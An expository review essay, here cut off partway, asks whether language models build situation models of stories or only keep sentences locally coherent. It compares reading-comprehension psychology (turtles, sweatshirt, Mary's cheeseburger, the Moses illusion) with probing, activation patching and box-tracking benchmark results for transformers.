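# Do language models build situation models or improvise surface coherence?

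## What is a situation model, and what would it take for a language model to have one?

A situation model is a reader's mental representation of what a text describes, including who is where, what has changed and why. Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch introduced the term in 1983 to distinguish a reader's understanding of events from their memory of the words. Researchers now ask whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, form anything comparable. These models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, trace the question to the models' fluency, which might reflect an understanding of the scene or only sophisticated pattern matching.

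Consider a story of three sentences:

> Ana opened a box that held only a key. She took the key out and put it in her pocket. Then she walked into the garden.

A reader who has finished the text knows that the box is empty and that the key is in the garden, though the text states neither fact. The reader infers the first from the word "only" and the second from knowing that things in a pocket travel with the person. Drożdż and Heilbron use the emptied box to illustrate that stories leave many states unmentioned for the reader to infer from events.

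Van Dijk and Kintsch distinguished three levels at which a reader can represent such a text, and most psychologists of discourse adopted their scheme, according to Graesser, Millis and Zwaan (1997), in *Discourse Comprehension*. The surface form is the exact words and syntax. If "took the key out" becomes "removed the key", the surface form changes and little else does. The textbase is the set of propositions that the text states, apart from its wording. A proposition consists of a predicate and its arguments, so the textbase of Ana's story runs roughly like this:

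- open (Ana, box)
- hold only (box, key)
- take out (Ana, key, box)
- put (Ana, key, pocket)
- walk into (Ana, garden)

The textbase also includes the few inferences that connect neighbouring sentences, such as that "she" is Ana. The situation model represents the state of affairs the text describes, including both what the text states and what it implies. It includes "empty (box)" and "in (key, garden)", which the reader infers by combining the propositions with background knowledge.

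Kintsch and Rawson's *Comprehension* describes a passage explaining that the valves of the heart open in one direction, like trapdoors, to let blood through. A reader with a correct textbase could repeat the passage and report that it was about valves. But without a layout of the heart's chambers to fit the valves into, that reader could not work out how the heart functions. A question that repeats a stated proposition is therefore a poor test of whether a person or a machine has a situation model.

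The scheme does not require three separate stores in the head. Kintsch and Rawson explicitly make no such claim, and Graesser and colleagues report doubts about whether a distinct textbase exists, since readers might use words and syntax directly as instructions for building the situation model. We shouldn't expect a neural network to have three separate compartments either.

Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, distinguish a situation model from a schema. A schema represents a stereotyped kind of situation, such as eating at a restaurant, while a situation model represents a specific one, such as a particular Thursday lunch at Chez Pierre. This distinction matters more for language models than it did for readers, because a program that has processed a vast amount of text has a great deal of schematic knowledge. It may correctly predict that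 a key is in a pocket because keys often are, without having kept track of that particular key.

In another 1983 book, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird called such representations mental models and emphasized their structure. Johnson-Laird (1985) wrote in *Logical Thinking* that the structure of a mental model corresponds to a state of affairs, not to a set of sentences. Suppose the spoon is to the left of the knife and the plate is to the right of the knife. A reader who arranges the three objects in a row (spoon, knife, plate) can see that the spoon is to the left of the plate without using a rule of logic. If the description instead places the plate to the right of the spoon, two arrangements fit, and a single model no longer captures the description. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, call such models iconic because their parts stand in the same relations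 as the parts of the situation, as far as possible.

Other psychologists use "mental model" and "situation model" interchangeably, including Venhuizen, Crocker and Brouwer in *Expectation-based Comprehension*. They built a small neural network that constructs a situation model word by word. They first defined a miniature world of 45 propositions about three people on an evening out, and sampled 15,000 possible states of that world. They then represented each proposition as a vector recording the states in which it was true, and later compressed each vector to 150 numbers. Propositions that tend to be true together have similar vectors, so the vector for ordering dinner carries information about being in a restaurant. The network has a situation model because its designers specified the situations, whereas a language model gets only text, and any representation of the scene has to arise as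 a by-product of predicting words.

It need not arise, because a text can hang together without one. Surface coherence is the fit of each sentence with the text near it:

> Ruth left her only cup in the sink all morning. At ten that morning she picked the cup up from the table and drank some tea. The tea was too hot, so she put the cup down and waited.

Each sentence picks up something from the one before, the grammar is sound and the events are ordinary. But the events could not all have happened, because the cup cannot have been in the sink all morning and on the table at ten. In a milder case, a passage contains no contradictions but still gives the reader no single situation to model. Zwaan and Radvansky cite an example by Samet and Schank in which each sentence connects to the one before, but the passage wanders from two brawling Danish fishmongers to a cousin in prison, a lost bathing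 cap and a double-parked car.

### What a transformer stores as it processes a text

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds the result of its computation to it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for each possible next token. To write, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

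Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then copies in a weighted mixture of their information. At "She" in Ana's second sentence, a head might put most of its weight on "Ana" and add information about her to the residual stream at "She".

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activations at "box" in the first sentence (the numbers the layers compute there) therefore depend only on the words up to that point, and they remain unchanged after Ana has taken the key. Later tokens can attend to them as long as the sentence remains in the transcript, meaning all the text the model can attend to at a given moment.

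A transformer cannot update a record by erasing it. It would have to write a new version at a later position, and its heads would have to attend more to the new version than to the old one. The number of layers limits how long a chain of such updates can be, because what one layer computes at one position can feed only higher layers at later positions. But a transformer may not need a new version, since its activations for the box, the key and the removal are all still available when a question comes. People have more need of a running summary because, as Graesser and colleagues note, they normally keep the exact wording of only the most recent clause.

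Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The difference affects how researchers can test for a situation model, because a base model given the question "Where is the key?" may produce another question instead of an answer. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore also compared the probabilities that models assign to a correct and an incorrect continuation, which doesn't require a model to know how to answer questions.

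### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activations. To build one for the emptied box, a researcher would run a model on many stories in which a box ends up empty or full, save the residual stream at a chosen token and layer, and fit weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high for empty boxes and low for full ones. The probe then has to classify new stories. If it succeeds, the fact is present in a form that a very simple calculation can extract, though the probe may only be detecting the word "took". *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the control tasks that researchers use to guard against this, in which they give word types random labels and train a probe on those labels. A probe that learns the random labels as well as the real ones has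 probably memorised words.

In a causal intervention, researchers change a model's activations and check whether its output changes as predicted. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts, such as one in which Ana takes the key from the box and one in which she only looks at it, and copy activations from the first run into the second at a chosen position and layer. If the model then continues the second story as though the box were empty, the copied activations carried information that the model uses. Researchers can also edit a single feature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives a grammatical example, in which they would change the representation of "these" from plural to singular and see whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples".

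Interventions are necessary because a network may not use the information that a probe can decode from it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a hypothetical network in which one part of a layer's activations contains a perfect picture of the world, but the rest of the network uses only the other part. A probe would find the picture even though it had no effect on the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something close to this in a transformer that counts objects in images. In its final layers, probes could read the total count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but patching could flip the answer from one to two. This shows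 that probing and patching can disagree, but a result from one small vision model is not enough to estimate how often they do in language models.

### Four tests

Right answers alone do not show that a language model has a situation model. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board state in noughts and crosses, but hardly anyone would say the table has a model of the game. Some researchers use a behavioural criterion, which is a reasonable minimum. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a character moves an object, and a language model with an accurate situation model should give the object's final location a higher probability than its starting location.

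Their own definition concerns the inside of the network. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into input, f₁ the part of the network up to some intermediate layer, and g a simple function, such as a linear probe, that reads the activations there. The network contains a world model if

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))),

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, such as a list of what each box holds. In practice the equation need hold only approximately. The restriction to simple functions does much of the work. With a complicated enough g one could recover the contents of the box from Ana's story itself, and that would be a fact about the story. For the same reason, Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function can read it straight from the input.

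This definition requires that a probe can decode the state, which is the first of four tests that a language model's situation model might have to pass. Another test comes from their further condition for a causal world model, that the model uses the state, so that changing the state changes some aspect of the output in the predicted way. If the model uses the state, its mistakes should also follow the state. For example, if the activations wrongly represent the box as full, the model should write as though it were full.

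*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the philosopher Harding's criterion for representation, which requires that a system use the information to perform a particular task, but objects that tying representation to tasks makes the notion less general. For stories, the tie seems worth keeping, because a model might use information about the contents of a box when asked about them but ignore it when writing the next scene.

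Neither condition involves time, and Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition. But a situation model of a story has to change with the story. The two remaining tests are that the model updates the state as events occur, before anyone asks, and that the state still guides the output after pages of other material. A transformer keeps old activations while their text is in the transcript, but they can guide the output only if later computation keeps retrieving the right ones.

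A model could pass any of these tests and fail another. The counting network held a decodable total that it did not use. A language model might answer correctly using its record of what each box first held, without updating that record when something moved. At the end of the second sentence, it might represent Ana's box as empty, but ten pages later write that she finds the key there. Or it might keep a state too long, so that the box's original contents still affect the story after Ana has removed them.

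### Tracking as events happen, or working it out later

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) illustrates two procedures that can produce the same correct answer. In its example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Someone swaps the contents of R and S, and the question is what Box R now contains.

With incremental tracking, the model updates its stored world state at the swap. It then represents R with the sock, S with the rabbit and T with the toy, and it answers a question about R by reading off R's entry. With reconstruction on demand, the model keeps the original pairings and records the swap separately. When asked about R, it uses that record to look up S instead and retrieves what S held at the start, so both procedures return the sock. In Oh and Demberg's notation, each box and its first object share a label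 k, and a swap of boxes i and j defines a map ρ with ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i and ρ(k) = k for every other box. To reconstruct the answer, the model applies ρ to the label of the box in the question and retrieves the object whose original label matches the result.

To tell them apart, we have to examine the model's representations before it reads the question, or check whether they encode the boxes the question doesn't mention. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the incremental hypothesis testable by stating that some fixed-length representation, such as the residual stream at the last token, should encode the contents of all the boxes, whichever one the question concerns. If the model gathers facts only on demand, a probe there should find only the contents of the box in question. The incremental version is a strong requirement,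 because a transformer could also update each box separately and store its latest contents at the last sentence that mentions it. Tang and colleagues therefore also probed the phrases describing each change.

Whether reconstruction counts as having a situation model depends partly on the definition. The original pairings and the note of the swap together determine where everything is, but so does the text. To get from them to the sock, something must still combine the pairings with the note, and a linear probe cannot in general do that. By the standard of Li and colleagues, a model that has stored only the pairings and the note does not yet contain the current state, though it may come to contain part of it once a question makes that part relevant.

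Reconstruction still differs from improvising surface coherence. When a model writes freely, choosing the next word can require working out a fact about the scene. Whether the model gets that fact right depends on how far back it searches and whether it finds the right events. A model that searched only the previous sentence could put Ruth's cup on the table. But if it found every earlier mention of the cup and combined them correctly, it would keep the cup in the sink without maintaining a representation of the kitchen.

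## Do people build situation models when they read, and how much do they leave out?

Readers are as hard to test as language models, because a person who answers a question about a story may have worked out the answer only when asked. Psychologists have therefore relied on indirect measures, such as which sentences people wrongly think they have heard and how long they take to read a line.

### Remembering the scene instead of the sentence

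Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972), in *Sentence memory*, played people sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." In a later recognition test, listeners often believed they had heard a version ending in "beneath it". They rarely made that mistake when the original sentence put the turtles beside the log. Zwaan and Radvansky point out that swapping "them" for "it" alters the surface form and the textbase equally in both cases, but changes the scene only when the turtles are beside the log. A fish beneath turtles on a log is also beneath the log. Listeners who remembered only the words or propositions would have made the mistake equally often in both cases.

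Few people have tried to repeat this result directly. Rachev (2025), in *Spontaneous construction of causally relevant spatial models*, ran a Bulgarian version and did not find a significant difference like the one Bransford and colleagues reported. A catalogue of replications lists no other attempt and labels the outcome of this one "uninformative", so Rachev's study does little to settle whether the original result replicates. Georg Jahn's *Three turtles in danger* (2004) suggests that the effect may depend on the story, since its readers seemed to form a spatial model spontaneously when the layout put an animal in danger.

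A sharper experiment by Fletcher and Chrysler (1990) separated all three levels of representation. *Modeling Multiple Levels of Text Representation* (Frank, Koppen and colleagues, 2007) reprints one of its stories, about an art collector called George. He owns a Persian rug, a painting, a necklace, a vase and a statue, listed here from cheapest to most expensive. The reader has to work out this order from scattered remarks, such as one that George's wife is angry to learn that the necklace cost more than the carpet. After reading ten such stories, participants saw one sentence from each without its last word and chose between two endings.

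| Choice of last word | What the wrong word changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| carpet or rug | the wording | better than chance |
| carpet or painting | the wording and the proposition, though the sentence remains true | better still |
| carpet or vase | the wording, the proposition and the situation | best |

Without a situation model, a reader would have mistaken "vase" for "carpet" as often as "painting". The small success with "rug" shows that readers remember some of the exact wording beyond the latest clause.

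Both experiments tested people after the reading, so the results show that people can work out the situation, but not that they had done so before the test. Someone who had stored only the propositions could have combined them during the test (the turtles are on the log and the fish is under the turtles, so the fish is under the log). They could also have ruled out the vase then, because George's story calls it one of the two most expensive treasures.

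### What readers have ready before anyone asks

Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987), in *Mental models contribute to foregrounding during text comprehension*, tested people in the middle of a story. John either put on his sweatshirt before going jogging or took it off. After two more sentences about John that didn't mention the sweatshirt, the word "sweatshirt" appeared on its own, and participants had to confirm as fast as they could that it had occurred in the text. They took longer if John had taken the sweatshirt off. In another experiment, participants also took longer to read a sentence that referred back to the object if John had left it behind.

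The two versions had equivalent propositions and put the same amount of text between the sweatshirt and the test, so a reader with only a textbase should have been equally fast with both. Since nobody had asked readers where the sweatshirt was, the difference in speed is better evidence that readers update something as the story progresses than the turtle study is.

Albrecht and O'Brien (1993) used a longer passage. Their readers learned that a woman called Mary was either a strict vegetarian or a lover of junk food. After several sentences about lunch with a friend, Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries. People read that sentence more slowly if Mary was a vegetarian. Her order fits the preceding lines in both versions, since she is in a restaurant with a menu, so a reader who checked each sentence only against its neighbours would have missed the inconsistency. This makes the design equally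 suitable for testing language models.

But readers could slow down without having a full picture of Mary's lunch. In the resonance model of Myers and O'Brien (1998), each new phrase automatically reactivates related material from earlier in the text, so "Mary" and "cheeseburger" could bring back "vegetarian" even if the reader kept no continuous record of her habits. Frank and colleagues place this model at the level of the textbase, because its network contains only concepts and propositions from the text. The reader still has to know that cheeseburgers contain meat, but could apply that knowledge only on reaching "cheeseburger".

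O'Brien and colleagues (1998) then changed the story so that Mary used to be a vegetarian but no longer was. Readers still slowed down at the cheeseburger, though less than before. If they had cleanly updated their situation model, they would not have slowed at all. An outdated fact about a character can evidently keep affecting readers who have understood the correction.

### Five dimensions of a story

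Zwaan, Langston and Graesser (1995) proposed the event-indexing model to explain what readers update in their situation models. The reader treats each clause as an event and indexes it on five dimensions: time, space, causation, protagonist and goal. The more indexes a new event shares with the relevant parts of the story so far, the more easily the reader can integrate it.

Zwaan and Radvansky illustrate this with a student called Peter, who takes the elevator to the fifth floor to talk to his professor about a draft. The story's second sentence begins with "He", which the reader links to Peter. No phrase signals a later time or another place, so the reader assumes that both are unchanged. The reader also adds the goal and the second person that the sentence introduces. If Peter then stops to chat with a fellow student, the reader keeps Peter's goal accessible until he reaches the professor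 or gives up the visit, so the relevant part of the story is not always the most recent.

A change on any of the dimensions requires some work:

- **Time.** Richter and Singer (2017) give the example of a sentence that begins "Three days later", which prompts readers to start a new event in their situation model.
- **Space.** A character who enters another room leaves objects behind, and those objects may become less accessible to the reader.
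- **Causation.** The reader looks for a cause of the new event. People who read that Mark poured water on a bonfire and that the fire went out were then quicker to confirm that water extinguishes fire than people who read that he had put the bucket down beside it.
- **Protagonist.** The reader sets up a new character, or works out that a new description fits an old one.
- **Goal.** An action that serves an unfinished goal is easy to integrate, and once the character achieves the goal the reader can let it go.

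Readers might revise a situation model piece by piece, or they might discard it and build a new one when a new event begins. *Starting from scratch and building brick by brick in comprehension* tested both possibilities by asking people to type their thoughts while reading a long narrative and to divide it into events. People mentioned a dimension of the situation more often when it had just changed, even if no new event had begun. They also mentioned the dimensions more at the start of a new event, even when little had changed. Readers therefore seem to do both, although typing their thoughts may lead them to update the model more than they would when reading silently.

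Readers do not pay equal attention to the five dimensions. Zwaan and Radvansky found a great deal of converging evidence that readers routinely follow causes. *Constructing causal stories* (2026) supports this from outside the study of reading. Across three experiments, people misremembered events in ways that fitted a causal model that kept causally relevant information and compressed the rest.

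### How a reader settles on one interpretation

Walter Kintsch's construction-integration model (1988) explains how a reader arrives at a single scene when the words allow several, which the event-indexing model does not. It has two phases. During construction, the reader activates the propositions of the current sentence and whatever those propositions bring to mind, including unsuitable meanings and wrong inferences. During integration, activation spreads through the links between these items until it settles. Items that support one another stay active, and items that conflict with the rest fade.

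Let a(t) be the list of activations at step t, and let W be a matrix of link strengths, positive for items that support each other and negative for items that conflict. Each step computes

a(t+1) = [W a(t)]₊ / (sum of the entries of [W a(t)]₊),

where the subscript + means that negative values become zero. Dividing by the sum keeps the total activation at 1. The process stops when the values hardly change from one step to the next.

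Till, Mross and Kintsch (1988) gave people a sentence about townspeople who were amazed that every building had collapsed except the mint. Suppose a toy version of the network contains three items, the buildings, a mint where people make coins and a mint that people eat. Each item has a link of 1 to itself. The buildings and the coin mint support each other with a link of 0.5, the two meanings of "mint" conflict with a link of −1, and the buildings have no link to the edible mint. If all three start at one third, the activations of the buildings, the coin mint and the edible mint are 0.75, 0.25 and 0 after one step, and they settle at 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network therefore eliminates the edible mint without applying a rule to the sentence as a whole.

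The reading experiment showed a similar pattern. Immediately after reading "mint", people were quicker to recognise words related to either of its meanings. About half a second later, they were quicker only for words related to the meaning that fit the sentence. It took about a second before they were quicker to recognise words related to an earthquake, which the sentence implies but does not mention.

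The construction-integration model explains how a reading becomes coherent better than it explains how a reader represents a scene. Frank and colleagues observe that most of the structure in the model's network comes directly from the text, with a few items of general knowledge added, and that Kintsch called the result an "enriched textbase". They built a model that starts from situations instead of the text. Like the network of Venhuizen and colleagues, it represents situations by how likely events are to occur together. The events take place in a small world where two children, Bob and Jilly, play, get tired and win games.

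### Readers often do not track location

A story about boxes and keys tests memory for location, the dimension readers seem most willing to neglect. Zwaan and Radvansky concluded in 1998 that there was no strong evidence that readers track space spontaneously, although they can when asked.

In *The Representation of Space in Mental Models derived from Text*, Langston, Kramer and Glenberg ran seven experiments on whether readers represent the spatial layout a text describes. In one story, Sam decorates an aquarium. He puts down a castle, a plastic diver to its right, a big rock under the diver and then some seaweed to the left of the rock. The seaweed is now directly beneath the castle, though the text never relates the two. In the other version, Sam puts the seaweed to the right of the rock, away from the castle. If readers arrange the objects in a mental space and notice what lies near the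 newest one, they should recognise the word "castle" faster when the seaweed is beneath the castle.

In the first experiment, readers were 22 milliseconds faster in the basic condition, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the second, they were 21 milliseconds slower in that condition. In the sixth experiment, people took 1,615 milliseconds to read a sentence about the first object when the newest object was nearby and 1,652 milliseconds when it was not. But a control comparison, in which the distance did not differ, produced a gap of 60 milliseconds, so the small effect probably came from some layouts being harder to remember.

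These readers did pay some attention to space, since in the same experiment they picked the right diagram 74% of the time for the simpler layouts and 65% for the others. Langston and colleagues conclude that people encode the spatial relations a text states but rarely notice others that the layout only implies.

Glenberg worked on both projects, and the later paper suggests that the sweatshirt result depended on attachment rather than distance. A sweatshirt that John is wearing goes wherever he goes, whereas the things in an aquarium only share a location. By the same reasoning, readers of the story about Ana should easily keep track of the key as she carries it into the garden, but may never consider how far the box is from the door.

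Studies that found stronger effects of space often had participants memorise a map first. In experiments by Morrow, Bower and others, people learned the rooms of a building and the objects in each, and then read about someone walking through it. They responded fastest to objects in the character's current room and more slowly to objects in rooms along the route. Rinck and colleagues later found that the number of rooms between the character and an object affected reading time, but the distance across a single undivided room did not. These experiments show that readers can keep track of a character's location in a building they have memorised, but not whether they do so when they read a novel without studying a map first. When Zwaan and van Oostendorp (1993) gave people part of a real mystery novel, the readers had trouble answering questions that required spatial inferences unless they had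 received special instructions.

Another classic spatial result has not replicated well. Mani and Johnson-Laird (1982) found that people remembered the gist of a description better when it fitted only one arrangement of objects, and remembered its wording better when it fitted several. Langston and colleagues report that Payne (1993) failed to replicate this, and they call the failure impressive.

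### The case that readers do as little as they can

McKoon and Ratcliff (1992) argued that readers leave out much more than distances. According to their minimalist hypothesis, a reader with no special goal automatically makes only the inferences that rest on quickly available information or that are needed to connect a sentence with the text near it. They accepted that people can build elaborate situation models, but claimed that people do so strategically and that many experiments had encouraged this.

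In an earlier study, McKoon and Ratcliff (1986) used a sentence about an actress who falls from a fourteenth storey during filming. Most people would say she dies. In a memory test, however, "dead" caused difficulty only when a word from the sentence came just before it as a cue. McKoon and Ratcliff took this to mean that readers had encoded the death only vaguely, perhaps as something bad happening to her.

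Readers may not even work out whom a pronoun refers to. McKoon (1991), in *Reading*, reports experiments with short texts about two characters, such as Mary and John, that end with a clause about what "she" did, where "she" can only be Mary. Earlier studies had found that after such a pronoun people recognise the name it refers to faster than the other name, but those studies presented the text slowly and often asked about the pronoun straight afterwards. When McKoon and her colleagues showed the words at 250 milliseconds each, close to a normal reading speed, and dropped the questions, the advantage disappeared. In one experiment, responses slowed between the point before the pronoun and the end of the sentence by 22 milliseconds for the right name and 41 for the other, but the difference was not significant. A third experiment, which brought the total to 117 participants, also found no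 advantage.

At the same speed, readers did connect a phrase such as "the criminal" with a burglar mentioned earlier, so the speed did not prevent all understanding. McKoon suggests that they attached what "she" did to both characters because both were in focus. The report warns against generalising from this, since writers normally use a pronoun when only one character is in focus.

Fernanda Ferreira, Kiel Christianson and others argued that readers often settle for an interpretation that is good enough. Christianson and colleagues (2001) gave people sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed." Most readers first take the baby to be the one Anna is dressing, then discover that "spit up" needs a subject. They correctly reported that the baby spat up on the bed, but many also said that Anna had dressed the baby, although the sentence can only grammatically mean that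 she was dressing herself. The two answers came from incompatible analyses of the same sentence. Ferreira (2003) found that people who heard that the dog was bitten by the man sometimes said that the dog did the biting.

Slattery and colleagues (2013), including Christianson and Ferreira, tracked eye movements to find out whether readers ever reach the right analysis of such sentences. They concluded that readers do reach it but don't discard their first analysis. Similarly, in the case of Mary's former diet, readers took in the new information but were still influenced by the old.

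In the Moses illusion, people miss an error about something they know. Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most participants answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. When the question named Nixon instead, they noticed the error at once. A reader who had fully represented Moses boarding the ark would have caught the mistake, so people apparently accept a word if it fits the general topic well enough. Situation models do not prevent such errors, and a reader focused on the number of animals has little reason to check the name.

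Shallow interpretations may also be temporary. In *The role of syntactic and semantic cues in preventing temporary illusions*, Stone and Rabovsky (2025) measured the N400, a brain response that is usually large when a word is unexpected, in 74 German speakers. After "the cop that the thief", the verb "arrested" often produces a surprisingly small N400, as though readers had briefly assumed the more usual event, a cop arresting a thief. Readers could avoid this illusion if neutral material delayed the verb, because they then had time to work out who was doing what to whom.

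### What the reader is reading for

Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994) defended the opposing, constructionist view. They assumed that readers pursue their own goals, try to make the text coherent locally and as a whole, and try to explain why things happen. On this view, readers therefore routinely infer a character's larger goal, the causes of an event and characters' emotional reactions. They do not routinely predict what comes next, infer what tool someone used or fill in states that have no bearing on the plot. Graesser and colleagues included the locations of objects among those states, so constructionists and minimalists agreed that an ordinary reader would not map Sam's aquarium.

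They disagreed mainly about goals and causes that lie further back in the text. Albrecht and O'Brien's result is evidence against the view that readers check only local coherence. Minimalists can reply that Mary's diet was easily available because the story had dwelt on it. That reply works only if there is an independent way to decide what counts as available, and Singer and colleagues (1994), in *Minimal or Global Inference During Reading*, objected to how McKoon and Ratcliff had defined their hypothesis.

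Garnham (1992), in *Minimalism versus constructionism*, called the opposition a false dichotomy, because local coherence often depends on a situation model. In "Ana put the key in her pocket and closed the box. It was empty now," the reader has to decide whether "it" is the pocket or the box. Grammar alone does not settle this, so the reader needs to know which of the two something was just taken from. If Garnham is right, even a reader who only tries to connect neighbouring sentences will sometimes need an accurate model of the scene.

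The reader's purpose explains many of the conflicting results. Singer and Halldorson (1996) had people read either that Terry was unhappy with his dental health and phoned the dentist, or that he was unhappy with his dental bill and phoned the dentist. Normal readers answered "Do dentists require appointments?" faster after the first version, presumably because they had inferred that he was calling to make one. Proofreaders looking for errors in the same sentences showed no difference. *The influence of situation models on the free recall of narrative texts* reports that people whose instructions encouraged them to combine a narrative with their own knowledge recalled more spatial information than people who were preparing to write a summary. They also "recalled" more things that fitted the situation but had never appeared in the text.

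After each new event, the computer model with Bob and Jilly adjusts its representation of the story to fit general knowledge about the world, quickly at first and then more slowly. It moves on to the next event once the rate of adjustment falls below a threshold. With a stricter threshold, it makes more inferences and takes longer, as human readers do when they have reason to read carefully. On this account, shallow and careful readers use the same process but stop at different points.

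### Does anyone have a picture at all?

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater goes much further than the minimalists and argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and desires to consult. In his account, the brain answers a question by improvising from memories of earlier thoughts, and the answer feels like a report of something that was already there. The book opens with Anna Karenina's suicide. Because Anna is fictional, there is no fact about what she wanted beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater maintains that if she had been real and had survived, her own account of her motives would have been one more interpretation, made up on the spot.

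Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which a computer tracks a reader's gaze and shows real letters only within a narrow window around it, with x's everywhere else. Readers usually have the impression of a full page of text, because each word is there when their eyes reach it. Chater believes that people make a similar mistake about their own thoughts, assuming they already had a thought because it comes to mind when they look for it.

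Chater also draws on choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch in at most about a quarter of the trials. When they missed it, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the face they had rejected had.

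This shows that people can invent reasons without knowing it. It does not show that they had no stable preference, let alone that they lack stable beliefs about things they care about. The faces belonged to strangers, and the choice had no consequences. Someone who immediately and consistently answers that Noah built the ark has something that lasts between questions, even though they may miss the error about Moses.

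Chater accepts that improvisation draws on stored traces of past thoughts. A critic could argue that a trace counts as a belief if it reliably yields the same answer to many different questions. That part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "belief". The two sides also disagree about whether the stored traces already fit together or people make them fit when they have to. This is a factual question, and it is close to the difference between incremental tracking and reconstruction on demand.

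The experiments on reading support Chater only in part. How quickly readers recognised the word "sweatshirt" depended on whether John was wearing it or had left it behind, though nobody had asked them about it. Even if the recognition test prompted fresh improvisation, readers had already registered something about the sweatshirt, because the improvisation would have had to start from different conditions in the two stories. The seaweed and the castle fit Chater's view much better, since readers apparently did not relate them until a task required it. Most plausibly, people keep track of a few facts about characters, causes and objects in use, and work out the rest when they need it.

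### What a fair comparison would require

If a situation model had to be complete and free of contradictions, people would not have one either. People make mistakes even on simple tasks, including an object-tracking task on which Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) found that small language models did better than human participants. Researchers should therefore give language models and human readers the same stories and questions, and compare their errors.

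Whether a model falls short of human readers depends on which facts it fails to track. A model that works out whether the seaweed is near the castle only when asked is no worse than the human readers of Sam's story. But a model that loses track of a sweatshirt John is wearing, or of why Peter went to the fifth floor, does worse than ordinary readers, who keep such facts in mind without prompting. Some influence from outdated facts is normal. A model that assigns a lower probability to Mary's cheeseburger because she was once a vegetarian is behaving as human readers did, though it should not go on to write that she still refuses meat.

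Models and people also need to be given matching instructions. If a prompt tells a model to track the contents of every box, its score is comparable with that of people who were told in advance to do the same, not with that of people reading for pleasure. To find out what a model does without such a prompt, researchers should compare it with readers who did not expect the question, using measures such as reading time for people and the probability of the next words for the model.

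Memory is the hardest thing to equate between people and language models, because a model still has the whole text after a person has forgotten most of the wording. Letting people look back at the text makes comparing their answers with a model's fairer, but the comparison then measures how well both can search. Without the text, people can be outscored by a model that retrieves a sentence they have forgotten. Testing people in both conditions would separate the advantage of keeping the text from any advantage in understanding it.

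## How accurately do language models answer questions about a described scene?

The most direct behavioural test for a situation model is to describe a scene, change it and ask what is now true. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, did this with boxes. A shortened item runs roughly as follows:

> Box 1 contains a book, Box 2 an apple, and Box 4 a brain. Someone moves the book into Box 2, puts a bell into Box 4, and then moves the bell and the brain into Box 5. What is in Box 2?

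The answer is the apple and the book, though no sentence mentions them together. A full scenario has seven boxes, each with room for three objects, and twelve operations that add, remove or move objects. Kim and Schuster asked about every box before the first operation and after each one, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions.

They designed the task to block shortcuts they had found in an earlier data set about coloured liquids in seven beakers. In 62.7% of those questions, the beaker ended with the same contents it started with. In another 24.9%, it had become empty, and the answer could be read from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". A model could therefore get 87.6% of the questions right without combining any events.

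The boxes task has no operation that empties a whole box, so no single phrase reveals the answer. General knowledge does not help either, because a model may have learned that eggs tend to end up in bowls, but it has no such basis for predicting a brain in Box 5. Kim and Schuster also made sure that no starting layout in the test was a training layout with different objects. In some versions they also changed the vocabulary, so a model whose prompt showed cars in boxes had to answer questions about furbies in containers.

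Even so, an overall score can mislead, because a model can answer correctly about an untouched box by copying the first sentence. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which got 97.9% of the untouched boxes right and 4.3% of the others. Both studies therefore report accuracy separately by the number of operations that affected a box.

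In 2023, most models failed to track the contents of a box through a series of described changes. OpenAI's GPT-3 and a smaller model called Flan-T5 mostly repeated the box's original contents, even after those had changed. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned alongside the box. After seven changes to a box, GPT-3.5 still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time.

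OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on a large amount of code as well as ordinary text. One version did well without later training on human feedback, which suggested that the code was the cause. Kim and Schuster speculated that code gives a stronger training signal because writing a correct program requires keeping track of its variables.

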